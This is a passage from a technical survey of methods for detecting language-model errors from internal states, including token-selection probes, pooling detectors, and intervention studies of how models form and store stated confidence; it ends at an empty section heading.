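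*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller contribution from hidden states, which improved the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about 3 points, a gain within the noise.

Wrong answers can sometimes be recognized from their text alone. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions from logical premises. When the models failed, they tended to write fragments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.818.

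The result changed when Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 finished conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.964, while the better of two text-only baselines scored 0.759. Most of that signal was also present in the output, where the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" scored 0.887 without any training.

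A detector may benefit from internal states even when they come from a different model than the one being judged. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's states at the end of the question. On full test sets, these probes mostly matched probes trained on the model's own states, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Where two models disagreed, probes on a model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. The states came from before the answer, so the advantage could be larger at the answer tokens, where the model has committed to a particular name.

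## Detectors that learn which tokens to read

Before a probe can read the exact answer tokens, something has to find them. A second language model can do this, as GPT-4o did for Luo and colleagues, but it requires an extra call for every response. Reading from a fixed position avoids the extra call but misses the answer in many responses.

Another option is to give the detector every token and let it learn during training which ones matter. This is difficult because the labels show whether a whole response is correct, not which of its tokens make it wrong. Copying the response's label to every token would mislabel many of them.

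Multiple-instance learning is a form of training for this situation. It groups items into bags and needs only one label per bag. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise.

### How HaMI selects tokens

HaMI, which Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, introduced, treats each response as a bag of tokens. Wrong responses are the positive bags. A small neural network reads each token's hidden state at one layer and gives it a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where a high score indicates an error. For a response of $T$ tokens, HaMI keeps only the $k$ highest scores and averages them, with

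$$k = \lfloor 0.1 \times T \rfloor + 1.$$

Training compares wrong responses with right ones. If $S_{\text{wrong}}$ and $S_{\text{right}}$ are the averages of the top scores in each, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MIL}} = 1 - S_{\text{wrong}} + S_{\text{right}}.$$

A second term, $L_{\text{smooth}}$, penalizes the squared difference $(s_i - s_{i-1})^2$ between the scores of neighboring tokens, which should usually be similar. HaMI minimizes the sum of the two terms.

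Suppose a model answers the Connecticut question once wrongly and once correctly, in ten tokens each time, and the half-trained detector gives these made-up scores:

| Response | The | capital | city | of | the | state | is | New / Hart | Haven / ford | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (New Haven) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Right (Hartford) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

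With ten tokens, $k = 1 + 1 = 2$. The top two scores average 0.80 in the wrong response and 0.25 in the right one, so $L_{\text{MIL}} = 1 - 0.80 + 0.25 = 0.45$. Only these four scores enter $L_{\text{MIL}}$, so the next training step pushes the scores of "New" and "Haven" up and those of "Hart" and "ford" down. This part of the loss does not push the score of "The" in either response.

The smoothness penalty sums to about 0.40 over the wrong response, and 0.25 of that comes from the jump in score from "is" to "New". The penalty pulls those two scores together, so tokens next to the answer tend to get raised scores too.

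A detector that relies on its highest token scores would normally raise more false alarms as responses get longer. HaMI's loss works against this by lowering the scores of the tokens in correct responses that look most like errors.

The full version of HaMI also uses a consistency score. The model answers the same question six times, and the score $P$ is the share of those answers that have the same meaning as the answer being tested. HaMI multiplies every hidden state in the tested answer by $1 + P$, so if four of the six answers match its meaning, HaMI scales the states by 1.67.

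### How much the selection adds

Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on Llama-3.1-8B, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, and the models answered them from memory. Each detector was trained on about 1,900 responses labeled by GPT-4.1. The main comparison is with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, applied to the last generated token. The table shows average AUROC over the four datasets.

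| Model | Last token, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | HaMI without consistency score | Full HaMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.834 |

Without the consistency score, HaMI beat the last-token classifier in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the median gain in AUROC was only 0.015. The 70B model's gains of 0.093 on SQuAD and 0.065 on BioASQ make up more than half of the total gain. With about 400 questions in each test set, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the individual gains could be noise. The two detectors also use different networks.

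An ablation that replaces HaMI's token selection with a fixed token comes closer to isolating the effect of token choice. The first four rows below all appear to include the consistency score, since the fourth matches the full version of HaMI.

| Tokens read | TriviaQA, Llama 8B | SQuAD, Llama 8B | TriviaQA, Mistral | SQuAD, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generated | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
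| Second to last | 0.878 | 0.778 | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Last generated | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| HaMI's selection | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |
| HaMI's selection, no consistency score | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.883 | 0.813 |

Selecting tokens improves on reading the last token by 0.007 to 0.030, with an average of 0.018. Adding the consistency score gives an average improvement of 0.033. In three of the four columns, reading the last token with the consistency score works better than selecting tokens without it. Most of HaMI's lead over older detectors therefore comes from asking the model the same question several times, which takes 7.6 seconds per question for the 8B model and 46 seconds for the 70B model.

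HaMI transferred well between datasets, beating Azaria and Mitchell's classifier by 7% to 9% when trained on one and tested on another. The same score may explain this, since agreement among repeated answers is informative on any dataset without training. Niu and colleagues don't report this test without the score.

The small gain from selection makes sense because the responses averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was never far from the answer. Niu and colleagues say that selection becomes more useful as responses get longer. Their four averages only loosely support this, since the largest gain came at 13.5 tokens.

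### Max pooling

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) retested HaMI on the same models and datasets, with about twice as much training data for most datasets and thousands of test responses. It compared HaMI with max pooling, a technique from older sentence classifiers.

A max-pooling detector computes 256 learned features for every token, keeps the largest value of each feature across the response, and passes these maxima to a linear classifier. Unlike HaMI, which selects whole tokens, it can take each feature from a different token. For example, if two features have the values (0.2, 1.5) at "New" and (1.1, 0.3) at "Haven", the classifier receives (1.1, 1.5), a combination that neither token has.

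The table shows the average AUROC over the four question-answering datasets and the AUROC on LongFact, where the models wrote detailed factual answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

| Detector | Questions, 8B | Questions, 12B | Questions, 70B | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 12B | LongFact, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Last token, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.742 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
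| HaMI without consistency score | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Full HaMI | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean pooling | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Max pooling | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

On short answers, HaMI's token selection did no better overall than a last-token probe. Without the consistency score, HaMI won six of the 12 comparisons, tied one and lost five. Its large gains on the 70B model also disappeared. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.866 on SQuAD, compared with 0.672 in the original study, and beat this version of HaMI on all four datasets. The classifier was probably undertrained in the original study, although the two studies also compressed the 70B model differently.

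Max pooling beat both mean pooling and HaMI without the consistency score in all 12 comparisons. It improved on the last-token probe by 0.04 to 0.05 for the two smaller models and by 0.01 for the largest. It also needs no repeated answers. Once the hidden states are available, it scores thousands of responses per second, while full HaMI scores fewer than one.

For max pooling, the network has to compute features from each token before the pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato instead took the maximum of the raw hidden states and then applied the network, max pooling scored below mean pooling in nine of the 12 comparisons. A single number in a hidden state means little without the others from the same token, and taking the maxima first separates them. Mean pooling scored almost the same in either order.

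Fujikawa and Sato attribute max pooling's advantage over averaging to larger gradients during training. If only $s$ of $T$ tokens activate a feature, the squared gradient for a wrong response is larger under max pooling than under averaging by a factor on the order of $(T/s)^2$. With two such tokens out of 18, the factor is about 81, up to a constant. The result assumes that all other tokens have exactly zero activation, and a larger gradient doesn't guarantee a better detector.

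Reading many tokens helped most on LongFact, where max pooling beat the last-token probe by 0.07 to 0.18 and HaMI beat it by 0.05 to 0.07. This fits the idea that a last-token reading gets worse as more text follows the relevant facts. But the AUROC values for the two larger models rest on very few errors, with 69 and 35 wrong responses in training, and GPT-5 mini labeled the answers from its own knowledge. The consistency score stopped helping, probably because two long answers rarely have exactly the same content.

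The last-token baseline in this study is named after *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, but it doesn't read the exact answer tokens that Orgad and colleagues recommend. Niu and colleagues also left out a comparison with a probe on those tokens. The results therefore show that learned pooling can beat a poor fixed position, but they don't show that it matches a probe on the exact answer tokens.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) has the same limitation. It reads responses with an observer, a separate model that did not write them, and it reports only two single positions, the second-to-last token and the end of the prompt. Neither was chosen to match the answer. Averaging over the response beat a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and observer. The second-to-last token scored between 0.63 and 0.70, and averaging scored at least 0.10 higher.

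Learned weights can also help before the model has generated an answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained a probe to weight the tokens of the prompt, and it beat a linear probe by up to 0.23 AUROC. For predicting the model's uncertainty rather than its errors, weighting the tokens equally worked just as well.

### Reading every layer and token

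A detector can also take the whole grid of hidden states, across layers and tokens, as input. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) stored the hidden states from all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B for up to 96 response tokens, about 25 megabytes per response. They trained five detectors on answers to SQuAD questions, using labels from another language model.

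On 5,000 test responses, a network that averaged over all layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.744. Averaging over tokens but keeping the layers separate raised it to 0.807. The best detector, a transformer that first compares tokens within each layer and then compares the layers, reached 0.858. Averaging over everything is a weak baseline because it mixes the best layers with the worst. The study also didn't test a probe at any single position.

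*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) tested whether such a detector needs the position of a signal within the response. Its method, LOTUS, discards token order. For each number in the hidden state at nine middle layers, LOTUS records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the response, along with the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. It then compresses these summaries to 896 numbers and trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on them.

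They compared LOTUS with ACT-ViT, which shrinks the grid to a fixed size and processes it much as a vision model processes an image. LOTUS had the higher AUROC in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. ACT-ViT's was higher in both TriviaQA combinations, by 0.011 and 0.031.

When Sharma and colleagues divided each response into consecutive sections and kept the sections in order, AUROC rose by at most 0.004, even with up to eight times as many features. Using only the maxima, without percentiles or layer changes, lowered AUROC by at most 0.008. For these datasets, whose responses had at most 64 tokens, detection seems to depend on how strong the largest activations are, not where they occur. Some tokens may still be more useful than others, because the maxima can come mostly from the answer.

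Their tests also address the worry that a detector only learns which questions are hard. When the comparison was limited to right and wrong responses to the same question, LOTUS scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on two datasets. But their baselines did not include an ordinary last-token probe either, so it is unclear how much of this performance requires the grid.

### How far one direction goes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that much of this complexity is unnecessary. They probed the last token in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets of prewritten true and false answers. The mean shift, $\delta$, is the difference between the average states for true and false answers, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used as a probe. It gave an AUROC of 0.834 on its own, compared with 0.952 for a logistic regression on the full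 state.

One direction is therefore not enough. In the bell-curve model, the two scores correspond to separations of 1.37 and 2.35 standard deviations, so the other directions increase the separation by about 70%. A direction that doesn't separate the classes on its own can still help if it varies with the noise along $\delta$, because a probe can use it to subtract that noise.

Lee and colleagues also removed $\delta$ from the states, and detection fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the mean shift is necessary, but the result is almost guaranteed for a linear probe. Removing $\delta$ makes the two class averages identical, and the best-fitting logistic regression then sets all its weights to zero. The same would happen with any two classes that a linear probe can separate.

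The stronger evidence for simple probes is that more complex ones didn't help. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Averaging linear probes from the five best layers gave 0.954, only 0.002 more than the best single layer. CLAP, which learns how much attention to give each layer, averaged 0.928.

These results don't cover the choice of token, because every detector read the last one. They also may not apply to a model's own mistakes. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction found with prewritten answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. A linear probe trained on generated answers could still work, but it would need a different direction.

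### Whether the selected tokens are the answer

If a detector learned to find the answer by itself, its highest-scoring tokens should usually be the exact answer tokens. Niu and colleagues show one example where this happens. They note that the detector can also select tokens close to the answer, and they attribute this to the smoothness term. They don't report how often either happens.

A single example from a short response is weak evidence, because two tokens picked at random from a ten-token response with a two-token answer would include at least one answer token 38% of the time. A proper check would compare the hit rate with a random baseline like this one, separately for right and wrong responses. It would also count the post-answer token separately, since a probe on that token detects correctness almost as well as one on the answer.

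The encoder in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* usually gave its largest weight to a token in the right answer. When the answer moved to the beginning or end of a sentence, the weight moved with it. But the encoder learned to recognize whether two responses give the same answer, not whether an answer is correct. Its training included pairs of responses with nearly the same wording but different answers, so the answer was often the main difference it could use. A correctness detector has no such pairs to learn from.

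Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, instead build the location into the training of their detector, sAwMIL, which classifies supplied statements as true, false or neither. It first trains on bags of tokens, then labels the highest-scoring tokens as positive and trains a second classifier on those labels. The training rule lets a token count as positive only if it belongs to the part that determines the statement's truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", so the selected tokens fall within the answer.

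Each of the 256 maxima in max pooling comes from an identifiable token, so it would be easy to check which tokens the detector uses, but Fujikawa and Sato don't report this.

### The first or the last token of the answer

Orgad and colleagues found that the last answer token was a better position to read than the first. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, seem to find the opposite. They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators marked the unsupported passages, and recomputed the output probabilities of the four models that wrote the responses. Entropy distinguished the first token of an unsupported passage from supported text with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the passage the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

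Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v).$$

Suppose that after "The capital of Connecticut is", a model gives "Hart" a probability of 0.40, "New" 0.35 and "Bridge" 0.25. The entropy is 1.08. If the model then writes "New", it might give "Haven" 0.95 and "London" 0.05, which lowers the entropy to 0.20. The probability was spread over several cities at first, but once the model has written "New", the rest of the name is nearly certain. "Haven" therefore looks reliable by its entropy, even though New Haven is the wrong answer.

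A probe on hidden states can work even when the next token is certain. In the answer "New Haven", a probe can use the complete name at "Haven" but not at "New". Entropy can therefore be most informative at the start of an answer and the hidden state at the end.

The two measurements also come from different places in the grid. Each state predicts the next token, so the probabilities for "New" come from the model's final state at "is". The entropy of the first wrong token is therefore measured at the output layer, one token before the answer begins, and does not measure the hidden state at the first answer token.

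The tasks also differ. Orgad and colleagues predicted whether a response was right, while Snel and Oh tried to tell unsupported tokens from all other tokens. Many of the other tokens are easily predicted words such as "of". The first token of a name is harder to predict, whether the name is right or wrong, so part of the 0.8 may reflect the difference between names and ordinary words. Comparing the first tokens of wrong names with those of right names would remove that difference, but Snel and Oh's control sorts tokens by their position in supported text, not by whether they begin a name.

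The unsupported passages were also longer than a typical short answer, with a median of six to eight tokens. The AUROC at the first token varied widely between responses. Snel and Oh suggest repeating the analysis with hidden states. Training a separate probe at each position within the marked passages would show whether a probe on the last token still works best when the answer is a long phrase.

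## Intervening on the flow of information through the answer

Because a probe can read information that the model never uses, researchers also intervene inside the model. The studies below rely on five methods:

- Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, such as the average difference between confident and unconfident cases, to push the model in that direction.
- Patching corrupts part of the input and then restores one hidden state from a clean run. If the output recovers, that state was enough to drive it.
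- Noising replaces a hidden state with an average over many inputs, which tests whether the model needs the original.
- Swapping inserts a hidden state from one question into the run on another.
- Attention blocking sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that one token can't read from another.

### Where stated confidence takes shape

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (ICML, 2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind used all five to trace how a model arrives at the confidence it states. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

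Gemma first gave short answers to TriviaQA questions. In a second run, the prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a newline, and a request for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote the rating. In the running example, the prompt would include "Answer: Hartford", and the newline after "ford" would be the post-answer token.

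Gemma might compute its confidence only when asked, at the final colon, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and store the result. The newline can distinguish these two accounts because it comes before the request, so its state can't depend on the request.

| Position | Steering | Patching | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
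| First answer token | No effect | Not reported | Not reported |
| Last answer token | Clear effect | Not reported | Not reported |
| Newline after the answer | Strongest at layers 21 to 25 | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 |
| Token after the newline | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon | Strongest at layers 30 to 35 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |

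Intervening at the newline affects the rating several layers earlier than intervening at the final colon does, as expected if the model stores its confidence at the newline and retrieves it later. Intervening at the colon before the answer has no effect. The state at that colon produces the probabilities for the first answer token, so the rating should have changed if it merely reported those probabilities.

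The steering vector was the difference between the average state of 25 confident cases and the average state of 25 unconfident ones. Gemma's answer was right in all 50, so the vector can't simply point from wrong answers to right ones. Steering the last answer token also worked, but Kumaran and colleagues set that position aside because its state holds the answer as well as any judgment of it.

In the patching experiment, replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages lowered confident ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token's state recovered none.

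The swaps suggest that the newline holds an assessment of the answer rather than a copy of it. Replacing the newline state in a high-confidence case with one from a low-confidence case lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it, with the largest effect at layer 26. Swaps between cases of equal confidence also brought in content from another case, but they did not produce these shifts.

Interventions can also disrupt a model just by creating states it never normally produces. Kumaran and colleagues report that all their changes stayed within the natural range, but by their own figures the stronger steering setting did not. At that setting, the cosine similarity between original and steered newline states was 0.992 to 0.994, while 95% of natural pairs had at least 0.998. The effect is probably still real, because the same setting moved the next token's state about as far without affecting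 the ratings.

The claim that Gemma assesses its answers automatically is less well supported, because the second prompt begins with a sentence that introduces a question and the model's earlier answer. This sentence suggests that some kind of judgment will follow, and it can affect the newline's state.

### The route from the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time to trace the information's route. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

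| Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newline reading the answer | About 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon reading the newline | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10% | No peak above the control |
| Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | About 10% | |

The order of the layers suggests that the newline collects information from the answer and that later layers pass it on to the final colon. The effect is modest, since the control block changed about half as many ratings. Blocking a link in some layers can't remove information that passed through it in earlier layers.

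In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separated the newline from the final colon. Stopping only the colon from reading the newline had no effect, but stopping every token after the newline from reading it changed 20% of ratings. The tokens in between apparently relay the information.

Many ratings also depended on information that reached the final colon without passing through the newline. When no later token could read any part of the answer, 70% of ratings changed, and 40% still changed when only the newline could read it.

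Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern as Gemma, with weaker steering effects. The results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. Patching and swapping worked at its newline, but noising the newline had no more effect than noising the next token. In probe measurements, information about confidence built up during the reasoning and peaked at the last reasoning token, so it could reach the final colon from there.

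### How much of the rating the newline explains

The study reports several values of R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that a regression predicts on data it was not trained on. These values look inconsistent at first.

| Predictor of stated confidence | R² |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer tokens | 0.08 |
| Six log-probability summaries combined | 0.10 |
| Newline state at layer 40, gain over the six summaries | 0.38 |
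| Newline state, in a comparison with the colon before the answer | About 0.75 |
| Colon before the answer | About 0.2 |

The often-quoted 38% is the newline's unique contribution, not everything it explains:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}.$$

The newline and the log-probabilities together therefore explain about 48% in that analysis.

The 0.75 comes from a separate regression, and it probably differs from the 0.38 because the two analyses penalized large weights differently. Each regression fitted 5,376 weights, one for each number in a Gemma state, to about 2,400 training cases. The analysis behind the 0.38 fixed the penalty at 1, which is very weak for that many weights, so the regression would have overfitted and predicted new cases poorly. The analysis behind the 0.75 chose the penalty that worked best at the colon before the answer and used it at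 every position. If 0.75 is closer to the true figure for the newline, the newline's unique contribution would be about 0.65 or more.

These values all concern stated confidence, not correctness. The average log-probability detected correct answers slightly better than Gemma's rating did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71), although the log-probabilities explained only a tenth of the rating's variation. Probes could also predict correctness at positions where interventions did not affect the ratings, including the token after the newline. A correctness probe that works at the post-answer token may therefore be detecting something other than the stored confidence.

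### Detecting and correcting errors

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same state helps a model notice its own mistakes. They showed Gemma a question and its earlier answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. The prompt no longer opened by announcing an earlier answer, and the request to verify came only after the newline.

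Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The study summarizes this ability as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers the model confirms, $F$ is the share of wrong answers it confirms, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A model that can't tell the two apart has a $d'$ of 0. Gemma had 1.67 on the full set of about 7,200 questions.

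The interventions used 1,000 questions, on which $d'$ was about 1.2. Corrupting the answer tokens reduced it to 0.09.

| Position | $d'$ after restoring its state | $d'$ after replacing its state with an average |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 1.23 at layer 15 | −0.21 at layer 22 |
| Newline | 0.89 at layer 30 | No change at any layer |
| Token after the newline | No recovery | No change at any layer |
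| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 at layer 35 | 0.0 at layers 40 to 60 |

The last answer token mattered more than the newline for Gemma's error detection. Replacing the answer token's state in the early and middle layers destroyed detection, whereas replacing the newline's state mattered only when the answer token's state was also replaced. At layer 27, replacing the answer token's state alone left a $d'$ of 0.82, and replacing both states left 0.31. Both positions seem to hold the assessment at that depth, so either can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

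Restoring the last answer token's state at layer 15 may restore a stored assessment of the answer, or it may restore only the answer itself, which later layers can then assess. The 74% recovery at the newline is better evidence of a stored assessment, since the newline is not part of the answer. But the newline's state could also carry a copy of the answer, and the follow-up doesn't repeat the swaps that addressed this possibility for stated confidence.

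A linear probe on the newline's state had an AUROC of 0.96 for predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.53 for average log-probability. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's visible outputs did no better than guessing. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.68 on this second task and the visible outputs scored 0.58.

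Kumaran and colleagues see this as a second-order system, a term from neuroscience for one whose confidence comes from an evaluation separate from the signal that made the choice. They go too far in arguing that a system without such an evaluation could never conclude that it was wrong, on the grounds that its chosen answer always had the highest probability. If a model gives "Hart" a probability of 0.40 and two other names the rest, "Hart" can be its best guess and still be more likely wrong than right. The log-probabilities' poor performance among wrong answers is much stronger evidence for a separate evaluation than this argument.

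### Whether the stored signal tracks truth or commitment

A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later decided whether to give its answer to a user or to say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, ratings on the ten-class scale predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. For log-probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of eight comparisons.

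A gap like this could arise even if the ratings contained only information about correctness, because a model might abstain whenever its confidence fell below some level. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings everything that the log-probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the state after the answer also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, before the models were asked to decide.

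Kumaran also found that the directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report the same for accuracy and stated confidence in three models. Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent signals, however. Two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ give scores whose correlation is

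$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in the states vary together. This can be high even when $w_1^\top w_2 = 0$. The follow-up contains a good example. Its probes for Gemma's verdicts on trivia answers and on language-inference answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, yet the probe from the inference task reached 0.93 on trivia, almost as good as the 0.99 of the probe trained there.

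*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tests a correctness probe more directly. The probe's input was the average of the answer tokens' last-layer states. Tran trained it on a model's first answers and left it unchanged while a user continued the conversation. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the model kept 81 wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, yet the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions these answers covered. The score also rose when the model switched to a right answer and fell when it abandoned one.

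Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. Another possible explanation is that repeating an answer already in the conversation shifts the states in a way that was absent from the probe's training data. The result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it failed on new questions for the other four models.

### Cutting the answer off from the question

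Whereas the Google DeepMind experiments change a model's output, Luo and colleagues changed the information available to a correctness probe to find out what its prediction depends on. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, on PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

The researchers first marked the exact question tokens, which name the subject and the property being asked about, such as "Connecticut" and "capital". For each attention link, they multiplied the attention weight by the gradient of the probe's loss, which estimates how much that link affects the probe. The values for links from the question to the answer formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that some predictions depend on the question and others don't.

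To test this, they blocked every later token from reading the exact question tokens, in all layers up to the probe's. The response stayed the same, so only the model's internal processing of it changed. If $\hat z$ is the probe's original prediction of right or wrong and $\tilde z$ its prediction after blocking, the definition is

$$\text{type} = \begin{cases} \text{question-anchored} & \text{if } \hat z \neq \tilde z, \\ \text{answer-anchored} & \text{if } \hat z = \tilde z. \end{cases}$$

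The models were right more often on question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve more popular subjects than answer-anchored cases did. The same pattern appeared when the probe read the last answer token, the token before the answer or the final token.

Luo and colleagues ran three further checks:

- Blocking random question tokens instead of the exact ones had little effect on the probe.
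- For right answers, they replaced the subject of the question with another, as if "Hartford" were the answer to a question about Ohio. Question-anchored predictions flipped much more often than answer-anchored ones.
- They removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. Question-anchored predictions changed substantially, while answer-anchored ones stayed about the same.

### How much the definition decides

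When Luo and colleagues blocked the question tokens, the probe's output changed a lot for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. This result alone proves little, because they classified a case as question-anchored if blocking flipped the prediction.

Whether an answer flips also depends on how close its original score was to the cut-off. If blocking the question lowers the log-odds of "right" by 1.5 for every answer, an answer that started at 0.60 falls to 0.25 and flips, but one that started at 0.95 falls only to 0.81 and doesn't. The two answers would be put in different groups even though the question contributed equally to both. The change in probability is also larger for the first answer, 0.35 against 0.14, because the sigmoid is flatter near its ends.

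The direction of the change could matter still more. If the probe usually labels an answer "wrong" when the question is removed, predictions of "right" will flip and predictions of "wrong" will stay. The question-anchored group would then consist mostly of answers that the probe had labeled "right", which would explain its higher accuracy and its more popular subjects. Replacing the subject doesn't rule this out, even though that check used only right answers, because a right answer that the probe had labeled "wrong" would keep that label whatever the subject.

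This is very unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the groups merely reflected the probe's first prediction, a second linear probe should tell them apart almost perfectly from the same states. Luo and colleagues report this test for three models, with AUROCs ranging from 0.75 to 0.93. A cleaner analysis would measure changes in log-odds, compare cases with equal starting scores, and count flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right.

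### The gain in detection

If the two groups need different evidence, a detector that knows which group an answer belongs to should do better. Luo and colleagues built two such detectors. Mixture-of-Probes trains one probe on each group and weights their outputs by the estimated probability $\pi$ that the answer is question-anchored:

$$p = \pi\, p_Q + (1-\pi)\, p_A.$$

During detection, Pathway Reweighting strengthens the model's attention links from the question to the answer when $\pi$ is high and weakens them when $\pi$ is low, by amounts it learns for each layer. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

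| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe at the last exact answer token | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes, combined | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| Mixture-of-Probes | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Pathway Reweighting | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

Luo and colleagues report a gain of up to 10%. Across the six models in their full results, Mixture-of-Probes added 0.027 on average and Pathway Reweighting added 0.052. Combining two ordinary probes added only 0.004, so most of the gain from Mixture-of-Probes must come from the grouping. This is probably the best evidence that the groups differ in some useful way.

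The larger gain is harder to interpret. The single probe was trained with default settings on 2,000 answers, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3-8B state, so it probably overfitted. Pathway Reweighting trained its probe with a different optimizer for only ten passes through the data, which by itself limits overfitting. Training a probe the same way without changing the attention would show how much the reweighting adds.

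### Knowledge or plausibility

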